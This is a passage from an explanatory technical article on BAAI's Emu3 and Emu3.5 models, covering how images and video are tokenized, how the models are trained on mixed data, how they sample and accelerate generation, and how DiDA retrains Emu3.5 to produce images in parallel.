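where the sum runs over all 184,622 entries. Words and vision tokens thus compete for the same probability, and the model has to learn that vision tokens follow [SOT] and that words don't. According to the configuration file from BAAI (2024), the input and output tables don't share their numbers, so the vision entries cost another 134 million parameters here. Together that is about 3% of the 8-billion-parameter model.

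According to the preprint, this larger vocabulary table is the main change from a Llama-2-type text model. The 32 transformer layers have no separate parts for text and vision.

BAAI kept the 151,854 text entries for Emu3.5 and placed the larger codebook after them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open multimodal model, describes a similar scheme. The model uses Emu3.5's tokenizer and adds the tokenizer's codes after the text vocabulary. It represents each image as a start marker, the image's dimensions, rows separated by markers, and an end marker.

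### How many tokens a video takes

The preprint puts the length of Emu3's videos at five seconds and 24 frames per second. It gives no token count for such a clip, but one follows from its other figures. Five seconds contain 120 frames. The tokenizer combines every four frames into one grid, which leaves 30 token frames, and at 512 × 512 pixels each has 4,096 tokens:

120 ÷ 4 × 4,096 = 122,880 vision tokens

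The clip just fits in Emu3's context length, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, which is 131,072. If each token frame has 64 row breaks and one frame break, the markers add 1,950 tokens, leaving about 6,200 for the caption and meta text. Only one more token frame would fit, so the limit at this size is about 5.2 seconds. At 720 × 720, the same five seconds would need 243,000 vision tokens, nearly twice the context length.

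The code released for images has a much lower setting, 9,216 tokens. That is enough for one 720 × 720 picture, which takes 8,191 tokens including row and frame breaks, plus roughly a thousand tokens of text. It would hold only two token frames of 512 × 512 video, or a third of a second.

*Emu3.5* reports a context length of only 32,768 tokens, yet the model can take in longer stretches of video than Emu3 because BAAI kept an average of 0.27 frames per second from its training videos. BAAI placed software transcripts of the speech between the frames. A 512 × 512 frame takes 1,024 tokens, so 32 frames would fill the context, and at the average rate they span about two minutes. The frames show the model the main stages of an event, but not the motion between them.

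### Reading a grid row by row

Unlike text, a picture has no built-in order, so BAAI used raster order, the most common choice. Regions that touch in the picture can end up far apart in the sequence. In a 512 × 512 video, the token to the right of a given token comes one place later, the token below it comes 65 places later, counting the row break, and the token at the same position in the next token frame comes 4,161 places later.

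The distance to the region below also changes with the width of the image, from 91 places in a 720 × 720 image to 121 in the 16:9 image described above. Emu3 records position with rotary position embeddings, as language models do. These rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to the token's place in the sequence, so the comparison depends on how many places separate two tokens. This method doesn't represent rows and columns, so the model has to work them out from the meta text and the row breaks. *LUMI* (2026), a paper on image compression with language models, addresses this by adding a learned vector for each row and each column, which restores the coordinates directly.

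Row order also puts some distant regions of the picture close together in the sequence. The last region of one row and the first region of the next are on opposite sides of the picture, but only a row break separates them in the sequence. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Linear Complexity* (2025) describes a model whose attention fades with distance along the sequence. Its developers had to add a rule for row ends to stop the model from treating these regions as close.

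Ordinary attention has no such built-in preference for nearby tokens, but similar models learn which tokens are neighbours in the image. *ZipAR* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plotted the attention of Lumina-mGPT and LlamaGen and found that much of it went to tokens in the same column of earlier rows, which occur at regular intervals in the sequence. The team then let each model start a new row before finishing the previous one, assuming that the far end of the previous row hardly matters. This removed up to 91% of the sequential steps on Emu3-Gen. The team shows only sample pictures as evidence of Emu3-Gen's quality, but the other two models' scores changed little at moderate settings. The row breaks helped because software that knows where they belong can insert them early.

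The forward-only flow of information is harder to get round. When Emu3 generates the top row of the kite picture, it has to place the kite before it has generated any sea, beach or person holding the string. It can't move the kite afterwards, so everything it adds later must fit that position. *Direction-Aware Diagonal Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) notes that in row order a token can use information only from regions above it and to its left. The paper proposes scanning diagonally, which keeps consecutive tokens close together and lets each use information from more directions, though the scan then keeps changing direction. Information also flows only forwards when Emu3 processes an existing picture. The vector for a grey patch in the top row can't reflect whether there is a street or an ocean below it, so the model can combine the patch with what is below it only at later tokens.

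Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, make the most thorough case against row order. They point out that a model trained this way can't fill in the top of a picture from the bottom. This is true of the standard format, although a developer could train on documents that put the known part first, much as BAAI did with captions. They also argue that image tokens violate the mathematical premise of autoregressive models, because each token depends on those after it as well as those before it. But the product of next-token probabilities is valid for any set of variables in any order, however strongly they depend on each other. The order does affect how hard the individual probabilities are to learn, which has to be tested by experiment.

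Esser and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2020, training transformers on the same image tokens in several orders, including spirals, rows in alternating directions and a zigzag curve. Row order did best, even though the zigzag keeps nearby parts of the picture closer together in the sequence. *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue* (2026) reports that grid tokens in row order are also easier to predict than tokens from a tokenizer that does not use a grid. However, when the researchers also trained the tokenizer to make the next token more predictable, the grid tokens lost the local structure that had helped. BAAI avoided this conflict by finishing its tokenizer before training the transformer.

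Tian's team replaced the line of regions with a series of increasingly fine grids. Their model first predicts a single token for the whole picture, then all the tokens of a small grid at once, then those of each larger grid in turn. They compared it with a row-order model of about the same size on ImageNet, generating pictures from categories such as "flamingo". FID, which is like rFID but compares generated pictures with real ones, improved from 18.65 to 5.22, and generation took about 1% of the time. The row-order model was an old one, and the test involved no text prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Emu3's simple order significantly reduces its quality and speed. The coarse-to-fine method would have required a different tokenizer and a different unit of prediction for pictures than for words, and BAAI wanted one procedure for both.

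## Training one transformer on the mixture

Once text, pictures and video were all sequences of tokens, BAAI could train Emu3 much like a language model, with a nearly standard network and loss. Most choices specific to Emu3 concern the data: which pictures to keep, how to describe them and when to add video.

### A language model's architecture

Each of the transformer's 32 layers has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, and the feed-forward network temporarily widens it to 14,336. The dimensions in *Emu3* imply about 5.6 billion parameters in the feed-forward networks, 1.3 billion in attention and 1.5 billion in the vocabulary tables, for a total of about 8.5 billion. BAAI gives the model's size as 8 billion.

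Each layer has 32 attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In the simplest design, every head has its own keys and values. Emu3 uses grouped-query attention, in which four heads share one set, so each layer has 32 queries per token but only 8 keys and 8 values. This saves memory, which matters for video because the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while the model generates. For a full context of 131,072 tokens, they take about 17 GB at 16 bits per number, compared with 69 GB without sharing.

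BAAI also adjusted the rotary position embeddings for long sequences. These embeddings rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key, some quickly from token to token and others slowly. A setting called the base determines the slowest rate. With the common value of 10,000, the slowest pair completes a full turn after about 54,000 tokens, less than half of Emu3's context. Emu3 uses a base of 1,000,000, so its slowest pair takes about 5 million tokens to complete a turn.

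Developers of text models also use these methods for long documents. BAAI added dropout, which sets a random tenth of the activations to zero at each training step, and says it did so to keep training stable.

### Weighing words against pictures

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the sequence with a weight for each token:

L = −Σₜ wₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The weight wₜ is 1 for a text token and 0.5 for a vision token. BAAI chose the lower weight to keep vision tokens from dominating training. If the model gives the correct text token a probability of 0.7, the logarithm is −0.36, so the token adds 0.36 to the loss. If the model guesses uniformly among the 32,768 vision tokens, the logarithm is −10.4, so the token adds 5.2 after weighting.

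Halving the loss weight of vision tokens still leaves a caption with a small share of the total weight. For a 512 × 512 picture with a 30-token caption, ignoring the markers, the caption has a total weight of 30 and the picture 4,096 × 0.5 = 2,048. The caption's share is therefore 30/2,078, or 1.4%, compared with 0.7% if all tokens had equal weight. Each vision token would need a weight of about 0.007 for the caption and picture to count equally.

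The caption's share of the loss itself is probably smaller still, because vision tokens are harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and on image tokens from Emu3.5's tokenizer, and estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. It was 1.91 per token for text and 5.67 for captioned images, equivalent to typical probabilities for the correct token of about 1 in 7 and 1 in 290. Much of the loss on images presumably comes from detail that no model could predict, such as the exact texture of grass.

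Emu3 therefore had to learn most of its language from text-only documents. A page of 2,000 text tokens has nearly the same total weight as a picture, so the proportions of the mixture matter more than the 0.5 weight on visual tokens. BAAI's account of Emu3's pretraining doesn't give those proportions, but BAAI does give them for Emu3.5, which has the same loss weights and drew 20% of its first-stage data from text-only documents. If that share is measured in tokens, text received at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or a third, of the total weight.

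Many other multimodal models don't have this problem. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes native multimodal pretraining, in which a single model learns from text and images from the start. Its method computes the loss only on text tokens, so the images serve only as context for predicting text. A model trained this way can learn to describe images but isn't trained to generate them.

### Choosing the pictures and videos

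Emu3's text came from the Chinese and English corpus that BAAI had used for Aquila, its earlier family of language models. The images came from the open web, BAAI's own collections and AI image generators. BAAI discarded images smaller than 512 × 512 pixels and scored the rest with LAION's aesthetic predictor, which estimates how highly people would rate a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. It kept images that scored 5.5 or more. It also used text detection and a colour filter to recover lower-scoring images that had little text and weren't monochrome, so that the data would cover ordinary scenes too.

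Selecting attractive pictures without writing suits an image generator, but a model that answers questions also has to read charts and documents. BAAI therefore added millions of images of charts, tables and text-heavy material, following a selection method from the DenseFusion project.

For video, BAAI followed a procedure from Stable Video Diffusion. Software split each video into clips wherever the content changed abruptly or the picture faded, and removed clips with too much text on screen. It then estimated optical flow, the distance each pixel moves between sampled frames. The flow score is the average distance divided by the frame's shorter side, so an average movement of 5 pixels in a frame whose shorter side is 256 pixels scores about 0.02. BAAI removed clips that were nearly still and clips with extreme motion, but the preprint doesn't give the cut-off values. Finally, the aesthetic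 predictor scored three frames from each clip, and BAAI discarded the clip if the lowest score was below 5.

### Captions from an older model

Captions on the web are often short or barely related to the picture, so BAAI generated new ones. It had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, describe about a million pictures in detail. It then fine-tuned its own Emu2 on these descriptions and used the fine-tuned model to caption the rest of the collection. For video, GPT-4V described the content and motion in eight frames per clip, and people corrected some of the descriptions. BAAI fine-tuned the image captioner on these video descriptions to make a video captioner. It described clips shorter than 20 seconds from 12 frames and longer ones in sections of 10 to 20 seconds.

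Emu2 has a CLIP-type encoder, which Sun and colleagues started from the weights of EVA-02-CLIP-E-plus, a large CLIP model. The preprint calls the captioner "Emu2-17B", but Emu2 has 37 billion parameters, so the captioner may have been a smaller variant, presumably with the same kind of encoder.

BAAI's claim to have dispensed with CLIP and diffusion is true only of the finished model. CLIP influenced Emu3's training through the captions and the aesthetic predictor, which scores a picture from its CLIP features. The preprint doesn't name the generators behind the AI-made images, but most image generators at the time were diffusion models. To the extent that Emu3 learned from diffusion models' output, it learned to imitate the kind of system that BAAI later compared it with.

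None of this affects someone running Emu3, which generates without loading any of those systems. It also doesn't weaken the evidence that a single network can learn both jobs by predicting tokens, because the captions were only training data, and people could have written them at far greater cost. But Emu3 doesn't show that a developer could have reached the same quality from raw web data, without earlier models to describe and select it.

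Synthetic captions also have side effects. If the captioner counts four birds where there are five, Emu3 learns to match five birds with the word "four". BAAI acknowledges that Emu3 follows detailed prompts better than short ones because the captions were long.

### Images before video

BAAI pretrained Emu3 in two stages. The first started from random parameters and used text and images, with a context length of 5,120 tokens. A 512 × 512 image with its markers takes about 4,170 tokens, which leaves about 950 for the caption. To avoid wasting space, BAAI packed documents together up to the maximum length without splitting any image. The second stage added video and raised the context length to 131,072, just enough for a five-second clip. In both stages the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, fell gradually from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero.

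The preprint doesn't explain this order, but a likely reason is that longer sequences take more computation per token. Multiplying a token's vectors by the network's weights takes about 15.5 billion arithmetic operations, however long the sequence is. Attention adds more operations as the number of earlier tokens grows, averaging 1.3 billion per token in a sequence of 5,120 tokens and 34 billion in one of 131,072. A token in a full-length video sequence therefore takes about three times as much computation as one in the shorter sequence. Long sequences also need so much memory that BAAI split each one across several processors.

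Video also provides less variety per token. A sequence of 131,072 tokens can hold one five-second clip with a single caption, or about 30 captioned pictures of different things. The model gains little from learning how a dog moves until it can draw one, so it makes sense to teach appearance with still images first.

### Emu3.5's larger training run

BAAI trained Emu3 from scratch, but started Emu3.5 from the weights of Alibaba's language model Qwen3 and continued training on about 13 trillion tokens.

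| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 64 |
| Width | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Starting point | random parameters | Qwen3 |
| Context length in training | 5,120, then 131,072 | 32,768 |
| Main source of video data | captioned clips | frames interleaved with transcripts |
| Weight of a vision token in the loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first stage's data was 55% interleaved video, 20% text, 20% captioned images and 5% captioned video. For the interleaved video, BAAI collected about 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes, or some 790 years of footage, and OpenAI's Whisper model transcribed the speech. A second stage of about 3 trillion tokens used higher resolutions and stricter filters, and added captions, summaries and a small share of image-editing examples.

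Videos already pair speech with pictures, so the largest part of the first-stage data needed no captions from another model. Emu3.5 otherwise relied more on other models than Emu3 had. According to *Emu3.5*, BAAI used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to rewrite the text for about 500 million image-text pairs and 30 million video-text pairs. BAAI also added pictures generated by open text-to-image models.

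During the first stage, BAAI tracked the loss on nine held-out datasets, and it fell steadily on all of them. Three came from the main types of training data, three joined questions from public benchmarks to their correct answers, and three came from fine-tuning data for tasks such as illustrated stories and step-by-step visual instructions. The benchmark and fine-tuning sets are more informative because they differ from the pretraining data. The loss curves show that the model was still improving after 10 trillion tokens, but they come from a single run, so they can't show how the loss would change with a different model size or mixture.

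Starting from a language model may have made the model worse at visual tasks. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained models on a trillion tokens each, with between zero and 800 billion tokens of pure text before the first images. The longer the text phase, the worse the models did at nearly all visual tasks, while the gains in language levelled off after 600 billion tokens.

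The fixed training budget explains part of that result. The model with 800 billion tokens of text had only 100 billion tokens of visual data, compared with 500 billion for the model that mixed the two from the start. In a second experiment, every model received 200 billion tokens of mixed training, but those with a longer text phase still directed less of their attention to image tokens. Emu3.5 trained on far more multimodal data than any of these models, so it may have overcome this disadvantage. BAAI's account of the pretraining doesn't include a comparison with a model trained from scratch.

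### What the mixture changes

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers fit the five constants to many small training runs. Computation C is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. The formula gives the best compromise: the ideal model size grows as C^a and the ideal amount of data as C^b, where a + b = 1.

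With mixed data, text and images can have different exponents. Three teams estimated them in 2026. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, published their results in March. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, followed in July, and Khandelwal's team in October. Their results for multimodal data differ widely:

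| Study | How images enter the model | Loss on images | With 10 times the computation, model size grows | Data grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | continuous features | diffusion-type | 2.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Wu and colleagues | continuous patches | none | 4.2- to 4.9-fold | 2.1- to 2.4-fold |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Emu3.5's discrete tokens | cross-entropy | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |

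(The first row is for models that use the same number of parameters for every token. The other two teams used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks.)

The July study, like the earlier *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), covers models that take in pictures but output only text, so it can't predict how well Emu3 would generate images. It is more useful for estimating how pictures affect a model's language ability. When the team added multimodal tokens equal to 10%, 20% and 30% of the number of text tokens, the mixed models needed about 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total computation to match the text loss of a text-only model. When the amount of text stayed fixed at 250 billion tokens, adding pictures did no visible harm. The largest model's average score on 16 text benchmarks was 44.8 without pictures and 46.0 with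 the largest share of them.

Changing the mixture also changed the best way to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. As the multimodal share rose from 10% to 30% of the text, the model-size exponent for multimodal data fell from 0.686 to 0.622, so a larger share of any extra compute should go to data. The exponent for text stayed near 0.65. An early abstract of *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* called the multimodal scaling law "highly sensitive" to the mixture, but the revised paper calls the shift modest.

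Tong's team found a potential difficulty for larger models, which is that the ideal ratio of visual to text data rose roughly as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. If that held for Emu3, going from 8 to 34 billion parameters would more than double the ratio. It may not hold, because Tong's team represented images as continuous features and used a diffusion-type loss.

Khandelwal's team came closest to Emu3's method, with 268 runs that used next-token prediction throughout. They describe the effect of one kind of data on another as a change in its effective amount:

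effective image data = image data × exp(v · h)

Here h is the share of text-only data in the mixture, and v is positive if text helps and negative if it interferes. For images overall, v was −0.583, but measured separately, it was +0.400 for describing images and −0.716 for generating them. If half the data is text, a token of image data is worth 22% more for learning to describe images than it would be without the text, but 30% less for learning to generate them. Images also interfered with learning text, with a coefficient of −0.558.

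The same study found that a second pass over image data helped 63% as much as fresh data, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. This may explain why BAAI relied so heavily on video for Emu3.5. Its 63 million videos yield about 6.6 billion frames, or up to 6.8 trillion tokens at 1,024 per frame, more than the 5.7 trillion tokens of interleaved video in the first stage. Captioned images were scarcer. If BAAI's percentages count tokens, the first stage used about 4,100 tokens for each of the 500 million pairs. A picture took at most 1,024, so the model would have seen most pairs three or four times. Mixture-of-experts models may overfit to repeated data faster than Emu3.5 does, so the later passes may have helped Emu3.5 somewhat more than the study's figures suggest.

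Interference also depends on the architecture. In the Meta and Oxford experiments, a transformer that used the same weights for text and images, as Emu3 does, was worse at both than models trained on only one of them. With separate feed-forward networks for text and image tokens but shared attention, it was better at both than the single-purpose models. The extra networks take more memory but hardly any more computation, since each token passes through only one feed-forward network. Training on both also helped in a version that predicted discrete image tokens, so a model like Emu3 could probably use separate feed-forward networks and still learn by next-token prediction.

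## Generating an image or video token by token

Emu3 makes a picture by continuing a document one token at a time, as a chatbot does when it writes a reply. The procedure is simple but slow, because a picture takes thousands of consecutive steps and five seconds of video takes more than a hundred thousand. BAAI abandoned parts of this procedure in Emu3.5.

### From prompt to pixels

For a 720 × 720 picture, the procedure in BAAI's released code is as follows:

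1. The code writes the prompt, the grid size "90*90" and the [SOT] marker.
2. The transformer processes this text and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The code rules out everything except vision tokens, adjusts the remaining probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the sequence.
4. The transformer runs again on the longer sequence. After every 90 vision tokens, the code inserts a row break.
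5. After 90 rows, the code adds the closing markers, and the tokenizer's decoder turns the 90 × 90 grid into a picture.

Emu3 learned to predict row breaks in training, but during generation the helper script from BAAI (2024) enforces them by counting the positions since [SOT] and allowing only the row-break token at the end of each row. Without this rule, one misplaced row break would shift everything after it sideways. Generating the 8,100 vision tokens, 90 row breaks and three closing markers takes 8,193 steps. A 512 × 512 picture takes 4,163.

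### Adjusting the probabilities

The code adjusts the probabilities of the possible next tokens and then samples from them at random, because the most probable token isn't always the best choice. In a patch of sky, for example, the most probable token may well be the same as the previous one, and repeating it would produce a flat area of colour.

The largest change comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique that Emu3 shares with diffusion models. At each step, the transformer runs twice on the vision tokens generated so far, once with the user's prompt in front of them and once with a negative prompt. The negative prompt in the *Emu3* repository lists faults such as "bad hands" and "blurry". If a token has probability p₊ after the user's prompt and p₋ after the negative one, its new probability is proportional to

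p₊ · (p₊ / p₋)^(s − 1)

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the negative prompt has no effect. The released code sets s to 3, which multiplies each probability by the square of the ratio.

Suppose the prompt asks for a red kite above the sea, and the next region could contain one of four things:

| Candidate | After the prompt | After the negative prompt | Guided, s = 3 | Guided, two best only |
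|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue sky | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.270 |
| white cloud | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.106 | 0 |
| red kite | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.648 | 0.730 |
| dark smudge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0 |

The kite is three times as probable after the user's prompt as after the negative one, so guidance raises its probability from 15% to 65%. At s = 5 it would reach 95%. A high scale makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces the variety between attempts.

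The last column shows top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, here with k = 2. BAAI's code keeps 2,048 of the 32,768 vision tokens. The cutoff matters because the probabilities of many unlikely tokens can add up. If each of the 30,720 excluded tokens had a probability of one in a million, the code without the cutoff would pick one of them about 3% of the time, or roughly 250 times in a 720 × 720 picture.

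Another common adjustment is temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the guided probability of the kite would rise from 0.648 to 0.859. The code doesn't set a temperature, so it stays at the software's default of 1, which changes nothing.

Running the sample code won't reproduce the conditions of BAAI's published image tests. The *Emu3* preprint reports that those tests kept 16,384 tokens and used a guidance scale of 5.0 or 5.5.

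### Why mistakes stay in the picture

Emu3 can't change a token once it has generated it, so if it places a kite badly, the tokens that follow are based on that mistake. A diffusion model can still correct the kite's position in later passes.

During training, the transformer always predicts the next token of an existing picture, but during generation it has to continue from its own output. An odd token creates a context that was rare or absent in the training data, which makes another odd token more likely.

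Longer sequences make this worse. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a serious mistake, independently of the others. The probability that a sequence of n tokens contains at least one serious mistake is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 34% for the 4,096 vision tokens of a small picture and over 99.99% for a five-second video.

In *SJD-PAC*, Kang, Shu and colleagues (2026) replaced a single token, 0.04% of the total, while a model was generating a picture, and the finished picture had a severe visible flaw. This is one selected example, so it doesn't show how often such damage occurs. They also hid individual earlier tokens from the image generator Lumina-mGPT and measured how much its predictions changed. For pictures, the change quickly fell towards zero as the hidden token got further away, while for text, distant tokens continued to matter. A bad token in a picture therefore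 mostly affects its neighbours directly, but it can affect more distant tokens through them.

### Continuing a video

A video is a longer sequence of the same kind, so Emu3 can also continue an existing video. BAAI converted two seconds of footage, 48 frames at 24 frames per second, into 12 token frames and had Emu3 predict the next 12. At 512 × 512 pixels, Emu3 adds 49,152 vision tokens to a context that already holds the same number. The tokenizer's decoder then turns the new tokens into two more seconds of video.

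Repeating the procedure with the newest frames as context gives a longer video. The preprint says Emu3 can extend videos infinitely this way. The longest successful extension it reports is eight seconds from a two-second original, and its evidence is a set of sample frames.

Eight seconds is enough to reach the context limit. At this size, the context holds about 5.2 seconds of video, including the frames that Emu3 is generating. From about 7.2 seconds into the resulting ten-second video, the context contains none of the original footage. If the camera turned away from a house in the first second and came back in the ninth, Emu3 would have no record of the house and have to make up a new one. Small errors in colour or shape can also carry over from each round to the next, because generated frames have replaced the real ones as context.

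### What thousands of steps cost

For each new token, the processor has to read nearly all the transformer's parameters from memory, about 15.5 GB at 16 bits per parameter. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor, reads roughly 2 TB per second, so this takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.05 milliseconds at the A100's top speed, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

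Generating a 720 × 720 picture requires 8,193 steps. At 8 milliseconds per step, this takes a little over a minute, provided the software handles both guidance branches in the same pass. BAAI's measurements in *Emu3.5* are consistent with this estimate. Emu3 took 260 seconds per picture with ordinary software and 68 seconds with FlagScale, BAAI's system for training and running large models.

A diffusion model of similar size would do far more arithmetic. Fifty passes over a grid of 4,096 positions make 204,800 position updates, whereas Emu3 processes each position once per guidance branch. But the diffusion model reads its parameters only 50 times and processes all the positions in parallel in each pass. Larger pictures still take only a few dozen passes, although each pass takes longer. With Emu3, doubling the width and height quadruples the number of steps.

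Video adds a memory problem, because the stored keys and values pile up. Each token adds 8 keys and 8 values in each of the 32 layers, and each of these has 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A five-second clip at 512 × 512 has 122,880 vision tokens, and storing their keys and values takes 15 GiB. Guidance doubles this to 30 GiB because the same tokens have different keys and values after the negative prompt, so the model needs to store both sets.

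The clip also takes about 123,000 steps, not counting the markers. At the speeds BAAI measured for still pictures, that would be 17 minutes with FlagScale or 65 minutes with ordinary software. The real times would be longer, because at every step the processor has to read the stored keys and values as well as the parameters. Towards the end of the clip, the keys and values for just one branch take up as much memory as the parameters.

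### Guessing ahead and checking

Since the processor is mostly waiting, it can handle dozens of tokens in one pass in about the time it takes to handle one. But each token depends on those before it, so speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead and then checks all the guesses in a single pass.

Language-model developers usually take the guesses from a second, smaller model. This works poorly for images because many tokens are almost equally plausible, so the small model rarely picks the one the large model would have chosen. Kang's team reports that EAGLE, a method of this type that works well for text, barely speeds up image generators.

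Speculative Jacobi decoding needs no second model. It begins with a window of guessed tokens, for example 64. The transformer processes the whole window at once and calculates new probabilities for every position. If a guess had probability q when it was drawn and has probability p in the new pass, the software accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). For example, if q was 0.20 and p is 0.15, it accepts the guess 75% of the time. The software checks the guesses from left to right. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(p − q, 0), then draws new guesses for the rest of the window.

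This rule gives each token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. A token comes up as an accepted guess with probability q · min(1, p/q), which is the smaller of p and q, and as a replacement with probability max(p − q, 0). These two probabilities add up to p.

The basic method roughly halves the time. Kang and colleagues found that nearly half of all passes yield only one accepted token, which is no better than ordinary generation. After a rejection, their method keeps checking the later guesses, many of which are still good because image tokens depend mostly on their neighbours. It also tries several alternatives for the next few positions. On Lumina-mGPT, this made generation 3.8 times as fast without changing the model's output probabilities, and they report that it also beat the other methods they tested on Emu3.

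Teng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Jacobi-Denoising Decoding for Accelerating Autoregressive Text-to-image Generation*, borrowed more from diffusion. They fine-tuned Emu3 to predict the next token even when the vectors for some earlier tokens contained random noise. During generation, the window starts as pure noise. Each pass predicts clean tokens and moves the noisy vectors part way towards them. The software accepts tokens from the left as they pass the check. Emu3 needed less than a fifth as many passes, but generation time fell by only a little more than half.

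ZipAR, which starts new rows early, also reduces the number of passes more than it reduces generation time. On Lumina-mGPT, He and colleagues cut passes by 75%, from 2,352 to 588, but time by only 45%, from 92 to 50 seconds. Their figure of up to 91% fewer passes on Emu3 therefore doesn't mean that it generates images eleven times as fast.

*FlashAR* (2026), a paper on another acceleration method, leaves speculative decoding out of its main comparison on the grounds that the gains are typically marginal. That seems too harsh for a 3.8-fold speed-up. Still, a model that takes thousands of passes needs a much larger speed-up to compete with one that takes a few dozen.

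### Retraining Emu3.5 to fill in a whole picture

BAAI addressed this with Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), a short extra round of training for the finished Emu3.5. After DiDA, the model still generates text one token at a time, but it generates all of an image's tokens in parallel and refines them over several passes.

A model that draws many tokens at once needs several passes because those tokens can conflict. For example, if a kite could appear on either the left or the right of a picture, with a probability of 50% each, drawing the two regions independently would produce two kites a quarter of the time and no kite another quarter. With more passes, the model can take the first draws into account and correct the conflict.

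Ordinary diffusion adds noise by slightly changing continuous values. A token can't change slightly, so discrete diffusion instead replaces tokens with other tokens or a blank. DiDA starts from a full grid of noise tokens, and each pass brings the grid closer to a finished picture.

To train this, BAAI gave every picture in the training sequences a second, noisy copy. The model learned to recover the original tokens from it. BAAI also changed the attention rules, which determine the tokens from which each position may draw information:

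| Type of token | Tokens it can use |
|---|---|
| Text | earlier text and earlier clean pictures |
| Clean picture token | earlier text and earlier clean picture tokens |
| Noisy picture token | earlier text, earlier clean pictures, and every noisy token of its own picture |

The noisy tokens of a picture can use information from one another in both directions, so the top row can depend on the bottom row. This removes the main drawback of row-by-row generation. The noisy tokens can't use the clean copy of their own picture, because it contains what the model is learning to predict. Text and clean pictures follow the same rules as before and ignore the noisy copies, so the model can put a finished picture in its context and continue with text.

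The adaptation took only a few billion tokens, compared with about 13 trillion for pretraining. Some came from examples that BAAI had already used for fine-tuning. The rest came from self-distillation, in which a model's own outputs serve as training data, so the fast version of Emu3.5 learned partly from the slow version's outputs. DiDA could thus build on what the model had learned through next-token prediction.

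BAAI also had to write new software, including a scheduler that switches between text, which grows one token at a time, and pictures, for which it reserves memory in advance. The software also stores numbers in 8 bits so the processors have less data to read. BAAI reports that these and other measures made generation at least 50% faster on four processors.

The evidence for the speed-up is a comparison of times for one picture:

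| Model and method | Picture size | Vision tokens | Ordinary software | FlagScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, one token at a time | 720 × 720 | 8,100 | 260 s | 68 s |
| Emu3.5, one token at a time | 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 512 s | 120 s |
| Emu3.5 with DiDA | 1024 × 1024 | 4,096 | 22 s | 10 s |

BAAI's reported speedup of about 20 times is close to the result with ordinary software, where DiDA cuts the time from 512 to 22 seconds, a factor of 23. With FlagScale, which a company serving many users would want, DiDA is 12 times as fast. The lower figure is the better guide to DiDA's practical value, because token-by-token generation gains more from good software than DiDA does.

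Emu3.5 scored 0.86 on GenEval both with and without DiDA, and DiDA lowered its scores by less than 1% on a test with longer prompts and another for image editing. These tests mainly check whether a picture matches the instructions, so they might not detect a small loss of texture or fine detail.

BAAI says that at ten seconds per picture, Emu3.5 is about as fast as diffusion models that use fast sampling. But people who downloaded the model couldn't get this speed. According to the *Emu3.5* model page, with news up to 28 November 2025, the released versions work without DiDA and may take several minutes per picture, and the DiDA weights are still to come. The page does offer a script that makes generation four to five times as fast using vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Among other things, the script schedules the two guidance branches in batches.

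DiDA weakens the claim that next-token prediction is all a multimodal model needs. Emu3.5 still learns almost everything by next-token prediction, but its fast version generates images by a form of diffusion. That version is still a single network with a single vocabulary, and it needs no separate text encoder.

### Diffusion after the tokens

After the tokenizer's decoder produced Emu3's video frames, BAAI passed them through two more networks. One reduced flicker and was built from the part of Stable Video Diffusion that converts between video and compressed data. The other increased the resolution fourfold. BAAI ran its video benchmark on the processed clips. The preprint criticises VideoPoet for its separate refining stage, but Emu3's videos had one too, although neither of its networks generates video by removing noise step by step.

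Emu3.5 brought back diffusion models for this last step. Its diffusion-based image decoder takes the same tokens as the ordinary decoder but produces an image with twice the width and height. BAAI started from the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained the model to generate images from vision tokens. The decoder originally needed 50 denoising steps, but BAAI then trained it to get similar results in 4, which made decoding about ten times as fast.

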